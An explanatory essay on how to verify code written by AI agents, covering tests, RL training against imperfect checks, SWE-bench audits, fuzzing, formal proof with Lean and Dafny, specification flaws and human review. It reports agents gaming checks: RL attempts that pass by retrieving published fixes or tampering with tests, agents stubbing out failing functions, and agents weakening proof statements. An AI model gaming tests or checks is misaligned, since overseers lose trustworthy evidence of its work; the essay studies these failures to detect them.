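Agents that were not given the tests built real libraries, but each library lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. These agents wrote their own tests, which checked pieces of logic but never operated the table as a user would. Providing the tests therefore made the behaviour more complete, and in four runs the agent achieved a near-perfect score with all the audited library parts in use. Withholding tests prevents an agent from fitting the program to them, but it also removes feedback that the agent can use to fix real faults.

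### Training against an imperfect check

Developers face the same problem on a larger scale when they use tests to train models. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that checking a coding agent's work has become harder than generating it, contrary to the usual expectation that checking is easier. People rarely write down everything they want from a program, and they often discover a missing requirement only when the program violates it. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, bases its claim on experience with such tasks, not on a proof. When someone can state a requirement exactly, checking a solution may still be much easier than finding one, as it is with a sudoku, whose rules are complete and fixed.

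The team wants three qualities in a verifier, its term for whatever judges the work. Scalability means the verifier is practical to use at the volume training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent it captures. Robustness is how well its judgments hold up against a model optimising against them. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, the team argues, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model acting as judge can cover more of the user's intent, but the model in training can learn to exploit it. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

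In one experiment, the team trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that passed the tests. Some attempts passed through improper shortcuts, such as finding the published fix online. The team then trained with a monitor that searched the record of each attempt for shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. Averaged over three sets of software repair tasks, the share of attempts that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

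The two kinds of pass together total about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so anyone comparing the two models by test scores alone would have chosen the one that cheated more.

As in METR's evaluation of Sol, undetected cheating counts as a clean pass. The 0.56% figure probably understates the remaining shortcuts, because the team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them. To reduce this risk, the team repeatedly had another model search recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. A count from a monitor that wasn't used in training would be stronger evidence.

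In a separate analysis of training attempts, 60% passed overall, compared with 72% of those that retrieved an existing solution and 47% of those that tampered with the tests. The rate for tampering may be lower because the team had already made it less likely to succeed, or because agents tamper mostly when they are stuck. The team could not detect either shortcut from the final test result, so it had to examine how the agent worked.

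### Tests that reject correct code

The software repair tasks came from variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark whose own tests can fail a correct repair. As OpenAI explains, each SWE-bench task gives the agent a real project's code and a description of a reported problem. The agent's repair has to pass tests that fail on the original code and must not break tests that passed before. Many of these tests came with the project's own fix, so they may check details missing from the description. If the original programmer called a new function `safe_path` and the test calls it by that name, an equally good repair that uses another name fails.

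In 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks intended to exclude faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct code. Those tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may contain more faulty tests, but the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to them because they weren't selected in the same way.

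OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited that one too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict and others vague or misleading. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

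OpenAI has a stake in these findings, because faulty tests lower its own models' scores. But *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern in another set of repair tasks. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks that a Qwen model never solved, so some tasks that looked difficult were probably just badly specified.

SWE-bench tests can also pass faulty code. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 29.6% of the repairs that passed the tests behaved differently from the correct one. A test result can therefore be misleading whether the code passes or fails. An agent that must pass a faulty test before it can stop may have to replace correct code with incorrect code.

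### When the code and the tests share a misreading

Projects like those in SWE-bench already have tests. The owner of the unpacker has none, and will probably ask the agent to write them along with the program. Suppose the request says to reject names that lead outside the upload folder, and the agent takes this to mean names that begin with `../`. It writes a check for that prefix and a test with an entry named `../config`. The program correctly rejects that entry but accepts `photos/../../config`, which leads to the same place. The agent has no test for the second name because it misunderstood the rule, and more tests based on the same misunderstanding wouldn't help.

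Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes an imagined case at the software company Salesforce. An agent misreads an ambiguous requirement early on, and everything afterwards is consistent with that misreading. The tests pass, a reviewer approves the change, and the team discovers the error only after release.

Tests are much less likely to share the program's mistakes if someone else writes them from the original request. Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten. If it writes both the program and the tests, about one program in ten may pass tests based on the same mistake. If a second author misreads just as often but independently, both will misread about one request in a hundred, and they would also have to misread it the same way for the tests to share the mistake. Another copy of the same model is unlikely to be that independent.

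Salesforce tries to settle what a feature should do before the agent writes any code. Its agents first write a specification that lists their assumptions and open questions. They look up whatever the existing code and documents can answer, and people decide the rest. For one feature, the only question left for a person was whether the program should clear a whole field or keep any fixed text in it when a user disconnects the field from its data source. The team chose to clear it, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft, so they corrected the specification and the tests before the agent started on the code. Pandey reports on two pieces of work at his own company and does not compare them with its previous method, so his report illustrates the approach but does not measure its benefit.

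### Other ways of testing

Held-out tests restore some of the value of a sample because the agent can't fit the program to them directly. But the owner has to withhold the results as well as the code. In the Microsoft experiment, the agents never saw the tests' code, but the names and results were enough for them to reach near-perfect scores. An agent that can try again after every failed check will gradually fit its program to the held-out tests too, so the tests provide their strongest evidence the first time the owner uses them. Even then, they are only examples, and an agent that works honestly can pass them all by luck or because the tester forgot the same case as the agent.

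In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. One rule for the unpacker is that packing any set of files and then unpacking them returns the same files. Another is that no archive makes the program write outside the destination folder. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input, and memorised answers don't help a program pass when the tool generates new inputs. But the tool has to generate inputs that could expose a fault. If it fills file names with random bytes, only about one name in 17 million begins with `../`. The tester can have it build names from fragments such as `..`, `/` and `\`, but must first think of that kind of attack. A long run of passes can also support a statistical bound on how often the program fails, though only for inputs drawn in the same way.

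Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of automatically generated inputs, usually to look for crashes, hangs and memory errors, which are easy to recognise without a detailed specification. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations of it.

Fuzzing can sometimes uncover a backdoor like the one triggered by a sixteen-character string in an archive's comment. Suppose the unpacker compares the comment with the string one character at a time. Guessing the whole string at random could take around 256¹⁶, or 3 × 10³⁸, tries. A fuzzer that can detect the program getting one step further after each correct character needs at most 256 tries per character, or 4,096 in total. An attacker can prevent this by having the program compare a cryptographic hash of the comment, because a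 partly correct guess then gets no further than any other wrong one. Even a fuzzer that triggers the backdoor won't report it unless the tester has configured the fuzzer to treat a file written in the wrong place as a fault.

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. If the tool deletes the unpacker's check for `../` and all the tests still pass, the tests include no archive that depends on that check. Ma and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when they disabled the resizing code. Some changes make no difference to what a program does, so even excellent tests may score below 100%. Mutation testing also does little to reveal a shared misreading, because the tool can't delete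 a check that the agent never wrote.

Differential testing runs the new program and an existing one on the same inputs and reports any difference. The existing program acts as the oracle, so the tester can use millions of inputs without writing down the expected outputs. This can also help catch places where the agent misread the request, because the existing program doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. Somebody still has to find out which program is wrong when the outputs differ, and both may be wrong even if they agree.

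### Projects that already had a strong oracle

Two of the largest published projects by coding agents relied on oracles that people had built long before. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch for just under $20,000. He writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback. The verifier had to be "nearly perfect", he says, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He could use test suites that compiler developers had refined over many years, and large open-source programs that the compiler should be able to build.

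The Linux kernel was the hardest target. It is one huge program, so a failure didn't show which files the compiler had mistranslated, and all 16 agents kept working on the same bug. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference, with a harness that compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had probably compiled its share correctly. If the kernel failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

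The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, though for one of them it relied on GCC for an early stage of start-up. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Zhao and colleagues later ran it on their own tests for the C compiler task, and it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the additional failures were invalid programs that it accepted, such as one that called a two-argument function with three arguments. They say it was developed against GCC's "torture" tests, which check that valid programs run correctly but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones. An unpacker tested only on well-formed archives would have the same weakness.

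The two accounts of the project don't quite match. Carlini describes a compiler of 100,000 lines that the agents wrote without active human intervention, while Zhao and colleagues describe one of 186,000 lines written under continuous human supervision. Carlini's agents kept changing the code after he published his account, which may explain the difference in size but not the difference in supervision.

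The second project started with an even better oracle, a set of existing tests that didn't depend on the language being replaced. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate its 535,496 lines from the Zig programming language into Rust in 11 days. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, calls this a crucial factor in making the rewrite possible.

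The agents took shortcuts here too. When Sumner asked them to get every part to compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Before accepting the result, he checked that the tests were really running. On one version of Linux, all 60,624 tests passed, with more than a million individual checks, and nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

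The new version still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. Sumner has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an important operation was inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig always ran the operation, but Rust left the whole line out of release builds. Developers' own builds kept the line and worked correctly. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

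The existing tests probably missed these faults because people had written them for the Zig version, where the same mistakes couldn't occur or were unlikely. After the rewrite, Sumner's team added continuous fuzzing of the parts of Bun that read JavaScript and other formats. By July the fuzzer had run them 100 billion times and its findings had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner also reports that the new release fixes 128 bugs found in the previous one. He works for Anthropic, and his count of 19 regressions includes only those noticed so far, but his account is unusually specific about what the tests missed.

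The owner of the unpacker also has an oracle, because established programs already unpack ZIP files. These programs should all agree on ordinary archives, so running them alongside the new program on thousands of real uploads would largely answer the owner's first question. They may disagree about an archive that gives the same file two names, and the owner would then have to decide what the new program should do. Fuzzing and property-based testing could search for an archive that makes the new program write outside the destination folder, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

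## Machine-checked proof

A proof could settle the question that fuzzing leaves open, because its conclusion follows from the program's code and covers every archive, including those no tester has thought of. In formal verification, a person or a model writes the specification and the proof in a logic precise enough for a computer to check each step. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq), the author writes out the proof and the system checks it. In Dafny, and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, the author annotates the program with claims about what it does, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof.

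### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that nobody can build a tool that reads any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. The owner might prefer such a tool because it would leave no proof to write. Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning the output it produces for each input. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Never writes outside the destination folder" is a behavioural property if we count the files a program writes as output, but "is under 100 lines long" is not.

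The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when run on w. With such a procedure, someone could write a program that reads the text of any program, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, this program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

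Now suppose a tool could always decide whether a program ever writes outside its folder. To find out whether M stops on w, we could build a program T that works in two steps:

1. T simulates M running on w and discards the result.
2. T writes a file outside the folder.

If M stops, T reaches the second step and breaks the rule. If M runs forever, T never writes anything. We could therefore use the tool's verdict on T to determine whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M and w, so the tool can't exist.

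The same construction works for any other behavioural property. A program that runs forever without producing output either has the property or lacks it. Pick a program G for which the opposite is true, and have T run G on its own input x as the second step:

T(x) = G(x) if M stops on w, and T(x) runs forever otherwise

T then behaves the same as G if M stops and the same as the endless program if M doesn't, so deciding whether T has the property would again solve the halting problem.

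All this assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real one has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle follow a program until it stopped or repeated a state. But a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this doesn't help in practice.

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that handles every program, but the owner needs to check only one. A proof about a particular program may be possible, though it is not guaranteed. For example, the Collatz conjecture says that a loop will reach 1 from any positive whole number if it halves even numbers and triples odd numbers and adds one, but nobody has proved it. Most useful programs are far easier to reason about, and an agent can write a program in a way that makes the proof easier. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a case in which models had to rewrite part of a decompressor before they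 could prove things about it, because its step-by-step style was awkward for Lean's proof tools.

Restricting the language also helps. If every loop must run a fixed number of times, every program stops, though other questions about its behaviour may still be undecidable. A tool can also work on an unrestricted language if it sometimes returns "don't know". The Linux kernel takes this approach with small programs that users load into it. It rejects any that its checker can't show to be safe, including some that are safe. Rejecting safe programs is a nuisance for a human programmer, but an agent can rewrite the code and try again.

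### A proof from an untrusted author

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. George Necula used this difference in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), which describes how to run code from someone you have no reason to trust. The code's producer must supply a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program.

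The receiver first sets a safety policy, for example that the program may copy data into a block of memory only if the data fits. A tool then goes through the code and produces a formula that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. Suppose the code copies n bytes into a block of c bytes after checking that n ≤ c. The formula is:

∀n, c: n ≤ c → n ≤ c

This is obviously true, and the proof is one line. If the author mistakenly wrote the check as n ≤ c + 1, the formula would be:

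∀n, c: n ≤ c + 1 → n ≤ c

This is false when n = c + 1, so it has no valid proof. Real programs produce much longer formulas. Someone also has to supply an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that holds every time the loop repeats. Finding invariants is often the hardest part.

The receiver regenerates the formula from the code it received, then checks the proof against that formula. If someone tampered with the code in transit, the original proof will usually fail this check. If the proof passes, the altered code still obeys the policy. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the code or why.

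Machine-checked proof avoids the need to certify the model. A sound checker will reject an invalid proof even if the model that wrote it has an undetectable backdoor. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies the same reasoning to unintentional errors, arguing that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again.

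### What must still be trusted

A checked proof shows that the program meets its specification, provided that the trusted computing base works correctly. That base includes at least the proof checker, the compiler and the runtime. The specification also has to describe correctly what the program should do.

Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project in 2013, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a proof-checking kernel can be written in a few thousand lines of code. Because the kernel checks every step, the model and the tools that search for proofs don't need to be reliable. The Lean project's slides from June 2026 list several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean, so that a bug in one should show up as a disagreement with the others. Dafny requires trusting more code, because it accepts the answers of its automatic solver, which is a large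 and complicated program.

Checkers also accept assumptions. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) points out that Dafny has annotations for skipping proof obligations. These are useful while work is in progress, but an agent told to make the verifier report success could leave them in. They are easy to search for, and the ImperialViolet report confirms that the finished proofs contained no `sorry`.

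The proof usually covers the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output. A bug or backdoor in the compiler can therefore make the program behave differently from the code that was proved. One remedy is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. In *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, Carlsson and Rönning chose one called CakeML for this reason, aiming to produce a verified executable program. Amazon uses a privacy library that was proved in Lean but bypasses the Lean compiler. A custom tool translates the library instead, and that tool has to be trusted.

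The runtime is ready-made code that is included in every compiled program and does jobs such as reserving memory and reading files. Few users look at it. Most proofs about programs also assume that the operating system and processor beneath it work correctly.

### lean-zip

AI agents have already written and proved a program similar to the owner's. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with minimal human guidance. zlib is a widely used C library for DEFLATE, the compression method in most ZIP files. The result, lean-zip, also reads and writes ZIP archives. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) puts the number of agents at ten.

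According to de Moura, Claude had no special training in proofs. It wrote a readable version of the compression code in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved properties of the code. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when he wrote.

The main theorem is about a round trip. If you compress any data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes), at any compression level, and then decompress the result, you get the original data back. With C for the compressor, D for the decompressor, d for the data and ℓ for the level:

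∀d, ℓ: |d| < 2³⁰ → D(C(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

Here "ok" means that decompression finished without an error. The format doesn't impose this size limit. Claude chose it because it was sufficient to complete the proof. The June slides give a newer version in which the caller sets a limit m on the size of the output:

∀d, ℓ, m: |d| ≤ m → D(C(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d)

No number of tests could establish either statement, but both are also true of a trivial pair of functions. Let C return its input unchanged, so C(d, ℓ) = d, and let D do the same, so D(x, m) = ok(x). Then D(C(d, ℓ), m) = D(d, m) = ok(d), as the theorem requires. This pair compresses nothing and can't read ZIP files made by other software. The theorem still holds because it relates C and D only to each other, not to the ZIP format.

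The theorem also doesn't cover data that C did not produce, which matters more to the owner. A stranger can make an archive with any tool, or by hand, and the theorem allows D to return anything for it. The theorem's newer version guarantees that D succeeds when the original data fits within the limit m, but not that D refuses when the output would be larger. The *lean-zip* documentation from March 2026, by kim-em, warns that the streaming decompression functions have no built-in limit, so anyone handling untrusted data should keep count of the output.

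The project also proves round trips for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, another format built on it, but the do-nothing functions would satisfy those theorems too. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! adds that the proofs cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum. Theorems about these can tie the code more closely to the format, because the do-nothing functions contain neither. But proving that D reads DEFLATE correctly would require a theorem that compares D with an independent definition of DEFLATE.

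Senjak (2018) wrote such a definition in Coq. Nobody could prove it right, because the only other definition, the published standard, is in prose, so Senjak tested it on a standard collection of files. The published standard also leaves gaps. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* lists questions that came up while Nayuki was writing a decompressor, so two careful people could formalise DEFLATE differently. For lean-zip, much of the evidence that the code follows the format comes from zlib's existing tests, which the do-nothing pair would fail.

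### Fuzzing the proved program

To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! describes an April 2026 experiment in which Claude attacked lean-zip. Claude was given the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up, and without the links to the original C library. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on the code for ZIP, gzip, raw DEFLATE and two other archive formats. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib.

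Claude found no memory errors in the verified code in 105.8 million executions, but it found two flaws elsewhere. The more serious was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, in the function that reserves memory for arrays. If a program requested an enormous array, the size calculation could wrap round to a small number, and the runtime would then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. A small archive that declared a false size could trigger this. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and therefore potentially any program that used the function, whatever its author had proved about it. A fix was pending when the post came out.

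The other flaw let an attacker crash the program. The part of lean-zip that reads the archive's directory tried to reserve as much memory as a file's declared size, without checking that size. The established `unzip` program compares the declared size with the real one first. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip, which also extracts the files, so the theorems don't cover the owner's question about names such as `../../config`. The project's documentation lists a related weakness, in which someone with access to the same computer could swap a folder for a symbolic link during extraction.

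*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. The researchers found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. In both cases, the faults were outside what the proofs covered.

The round-trip theorem probably explains little of the clean result, though, because it doesn't mention memory. Lean, like Java and most of Rust, prevents ordinary code from reading or writing outside an array, whether or not its author has proved anything else. The experiment had no comparison program in one of those other languages, so it can't show how much the proofs added. It does show that a flaw in the trusted computing base can matter in practice, since one weekend of automated searching was enough to find one.

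### The falling cost of proof

Formal verification has been rare mainly because it is expensive. Kleppmann cites seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. For most software, he argues, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of a proof. In December 2025, he predicted that AI models would make proofs cheap enough for verification to become mainstream, and that people would then stop reading AI-generated code, much as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. At the time, a specialist still had to guide the models.

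ImperialViolet describes how little time and money a small proof took by July 2026. Its author was writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a compression format, and wanted to verify the function that builds one of its decoding tables. The standard supplies three sample tables for testing, whereas the theorem to be proved covers every table the function can build. It states that the table has the right size, that each symbol gets the number of entries its probability requires, that no entry leads outside the table, and that for each symbol in use exactly one entry leads to any given position. Several models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the allowance of a $20-a-month subscription.

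This theorem applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it too. Testing the function on the three sample tables rules that out. The author also cautions that proofs may scale badly to larger systems, and the finished decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one.

Larger projects provide some evidence. The Lean slides describe a 39,000-line proof about the safety checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. It took 27 working days with Claude's help, against an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow from GitHub's research group that examines a codebase, writes specifications and proves theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, it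 produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't show how much the workflow established, because a theorem can be trivial and the agents chose what to prove. The bugs are better evidence because they are faults in real code that people can recognise without trusting a specification.

De Moura expects proofs to be most useful when programmers combine components. Two parts can each pass their own tests and still fail together, as Zhao and colleagues found with databases written by agents. If each part has a proof against a shared specification, de Moura argues, the combination is correct by construction. He also claims that a test suite can always be gamed, but "A proof cannot be gamed." Both arguments depend on the specification being right.

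### The right specification

*The Specification Spectrum* objects that formal verification only moves the difficulty to the specification. Proving a whole system correct requires a complete and flawless specification, which for a messy real application can be "significantly harder and longer" to write than the application. The verified core also has to work with unverified databases, parsers and libraries.

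In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) replies that people can check a short statement and leave the long proof to the machine. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda accepts that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all", but argues that checking whether the formal statement matches the intended one takes much less work than checking the proof. Kleppmann agrees that the specification becomes the main challenge, but considers it far easier than writing proofs by hand.

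The unpacker shows how far this goes. Let W(a) be the set of paths that the program writes to when it unpacks archive a, and let F be the destination folder. The rule that no file may escape is:

∀a, ∀p ∈ W(a): resolve(p) ∈ F

This line is much shorter than the program, but its meaning depends mostly on the definition of "resolve", which works out where a path really leads. The definition has to handle `..`, symbolic links and, on Windows, backslashes. If it treats a backslash as an ordinary character, an agent can give a valid proof for an unpacker that lets `..\config` through. The owner therefore has to check the definitions and assumptions as well as the line. That is still less work than reading the whole program, and the owner can state this rule without specifying anything else about ZIP files.

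Specifying that the files come out correctly is harder, because that requires a definition of the format. De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification and having the AI prove that a fast one is equivalent to it. Similarly, Theorem Labs reports that it generated the specifications for 1,276 translations in *lf-lean* automatically, which is possible because a translation has an original to match. These methods work if someone already has a program or text that defines exactly what is wanted. A new online shop has no such original, and its owners may change the requirements every week.

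Reports differ on how well models write specifications. *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*, a case report on the fault behind the 2023 failure of UK air traffic control, found models "not great at specs" but excellent at routine proofs. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes a Codex-based agent that wrote specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android. The researchers used these specifications to look for bugs rather than to prove the system correct, and found four substantial, previously unknown ones. A specification can therefore be useful before anyone is sure it is right, because each disagreement with the code gives people something specific to investigate.

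Agreement between code and its specification is weaker evidence if the same agent wrote both. De Moura says that writing a proof exposes hidden assumptions, and that wrong ones show up as steps that can't be completed. This happens when an assumption conflicts with the rest of the specification. But the agent that checked only for names beginning with `../` could write its misreading into the specification and prove the code correct without difficulty.

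An agent that controls the statement to be proved can also weaken it until the proof is easy. Vempaty and colleagues found an example in an early version of their system for generating verified code. One component's specification defined the correct result, but the condition the model attached to its code required only that the result be at least zero. The code always returned zero, and Dafny accepted it. They added an automatic check that the proved condition refers to the specification. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check, although some may have had meaningful conditions that didn't mention the specification. The check also doesn't assess whether the specification itself is any good. It is safer to settle the statement before the agent starts on the code, and to confirm at the end that the agent has proved it unchanged.

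### Benchmarks of verified code

Success rates on verified code range from a few per cent to almost 100%, partly because the benchmarks test different things. The lowest figure below comes from the only one of the four tests in which the model also had to write a specification that passed.

| Benchmark | What the models had to write | Reported success | Where the specifications came from |
|---|---|---|---|
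| DafnyBench, 2025 results | Missing proof hints | 89% for the best model, 96% for all models combined | Supplied with each program |
| Vericoding benchmark, 2025 | Program and proof | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean | Supplied, some after translation by a language model |
| CLEVER, 2026 audit | Program and proof | 92.3% of tasks with sound specifications | People wrote them, and half were flawed |
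| VeriContest, LeetCode problems, 2026 | Specification, program and proof | 7.79% | The model wrote them, and test cases checked them |

The first two rows come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which also reports that the best result on DafnyBench was 68% in June 2024. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis by one of the contributors, cautions that DafnyBench tests only small repairs to existing proofs. The figures for Verus and Lean are probably out of date, because newer models have achieved a lot in Lean.

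*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) provides the best evidence on who checks the specifications. It audits CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 short programming tasks, each with a prose description and a human-written formal specification. The original evaluation completed only one task from start to finish. Sosso and colleagues tried again with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5, and asked the agents to report any task they believed was impossible and explain why.

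The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every one. Fifteen of the faulty specifications used "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was needed. For example, suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. With "and", the specification also requires every input list to be non-empty, which no program can ensure. Two more tasks were impossible because they depended on unsolved problems in mathematics, one about the Collatz sequence.

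Claude proved programs correct for 104 of the 161 original specifications, but 34 of those 104 were flawed, so about a third of its successes were valid proofs of the wrong statement. This happened more often when the error made the specification weaker and so easier to satisfy. Sosso and colleagues found most of the errors by having the agents write their own specifications from the prose and try to prove them equivalent to the official ones. The owner could do the same by asking two agents to formalise the request separately and looking into any difference.

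The agents' own specifications did better than the official ones. With some guidance, Claude wrote specifications for 157 of the 161 tasks that it later judged to be valid readings of the prose, and the auditors inspected its reasoning. Over two attempts, it went from prose to a proved program with a valid specification on 151 of the 157 tasks whose fixed parts had no defects. These results conflict with the criticism of models' specifications in the flight-plan report, but the tasks were very different. CLEVER's tasks are short, self-contained functions with a full description, adapted from a benchmark that has been public since 2021. Even on these tasks, 13 sound specifications had another defensible reading that no agent managed to match to the official one.

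A high verification rate can also mean that there was little to verify. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt another team's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 164 simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted ones stated any condition on the result. For the rest, Dafny checked properties such as whether the program stops, and took the examples of correct output as assumptions. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification.

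Their own system makes every proof refer to a specification, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 on VeriContest. Possible causes include weak specifications and faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust. For the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, the researchers turned each specification into a program and checked whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 passed all the checks, which is 7.79% of the 6,870 attempts, the figure shown in the table. The best previously published result was 5.51%, for GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different budgets and procedures.

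Speed is easy to leave out of a specification. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty tasks in a Dafny version of a programming contest benchmark. After conversion to Python, only 6 passed the contest's own tests. Of the other 46, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, but none gave a wrong answer. Similarly, an unpacker could be proved never to write a file outside its target folder and still keep the server busy for hours on one archive.

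## Review by people and by other models

A programmer reading the unpacker might notice a loop that could run for hours, even if the specification had no speed requirement. Readers can use anything they know about the request, the rest of the project and the ways such programs fail.

### What readers find and what they miss

Anyone who had opened the files would have caught some of the worst failures in the testing experiments, such as the C compiler that was only a table of stored answers. Reading the code can also show that the agent misunderstood the request, as when it checked only for names beginning with `../`. Tests rarely detect code that works but makes the project worse, such as a second copy of an existing function.

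METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' reviews. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

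Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, faults that better tests could in principle have caught. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had previously accepted, so one reviewer's verdict is a noisy measure of quality.

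Human reviewers can miss faults that appear only when code is in use. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) describes a New Relic study in which engineering leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's code at review, but the AI-generated code produced close to twice as many critical faults in use as peer-reviewed human code. Its weaknesses included unusual inputs, outdated library calls and concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with each other. For example, two uploads might unpack into the same temporary folder only if they arrive within the same second. New Relic sells software for monitoring running programs, so it has an interest in finding that faults appear at that stage.

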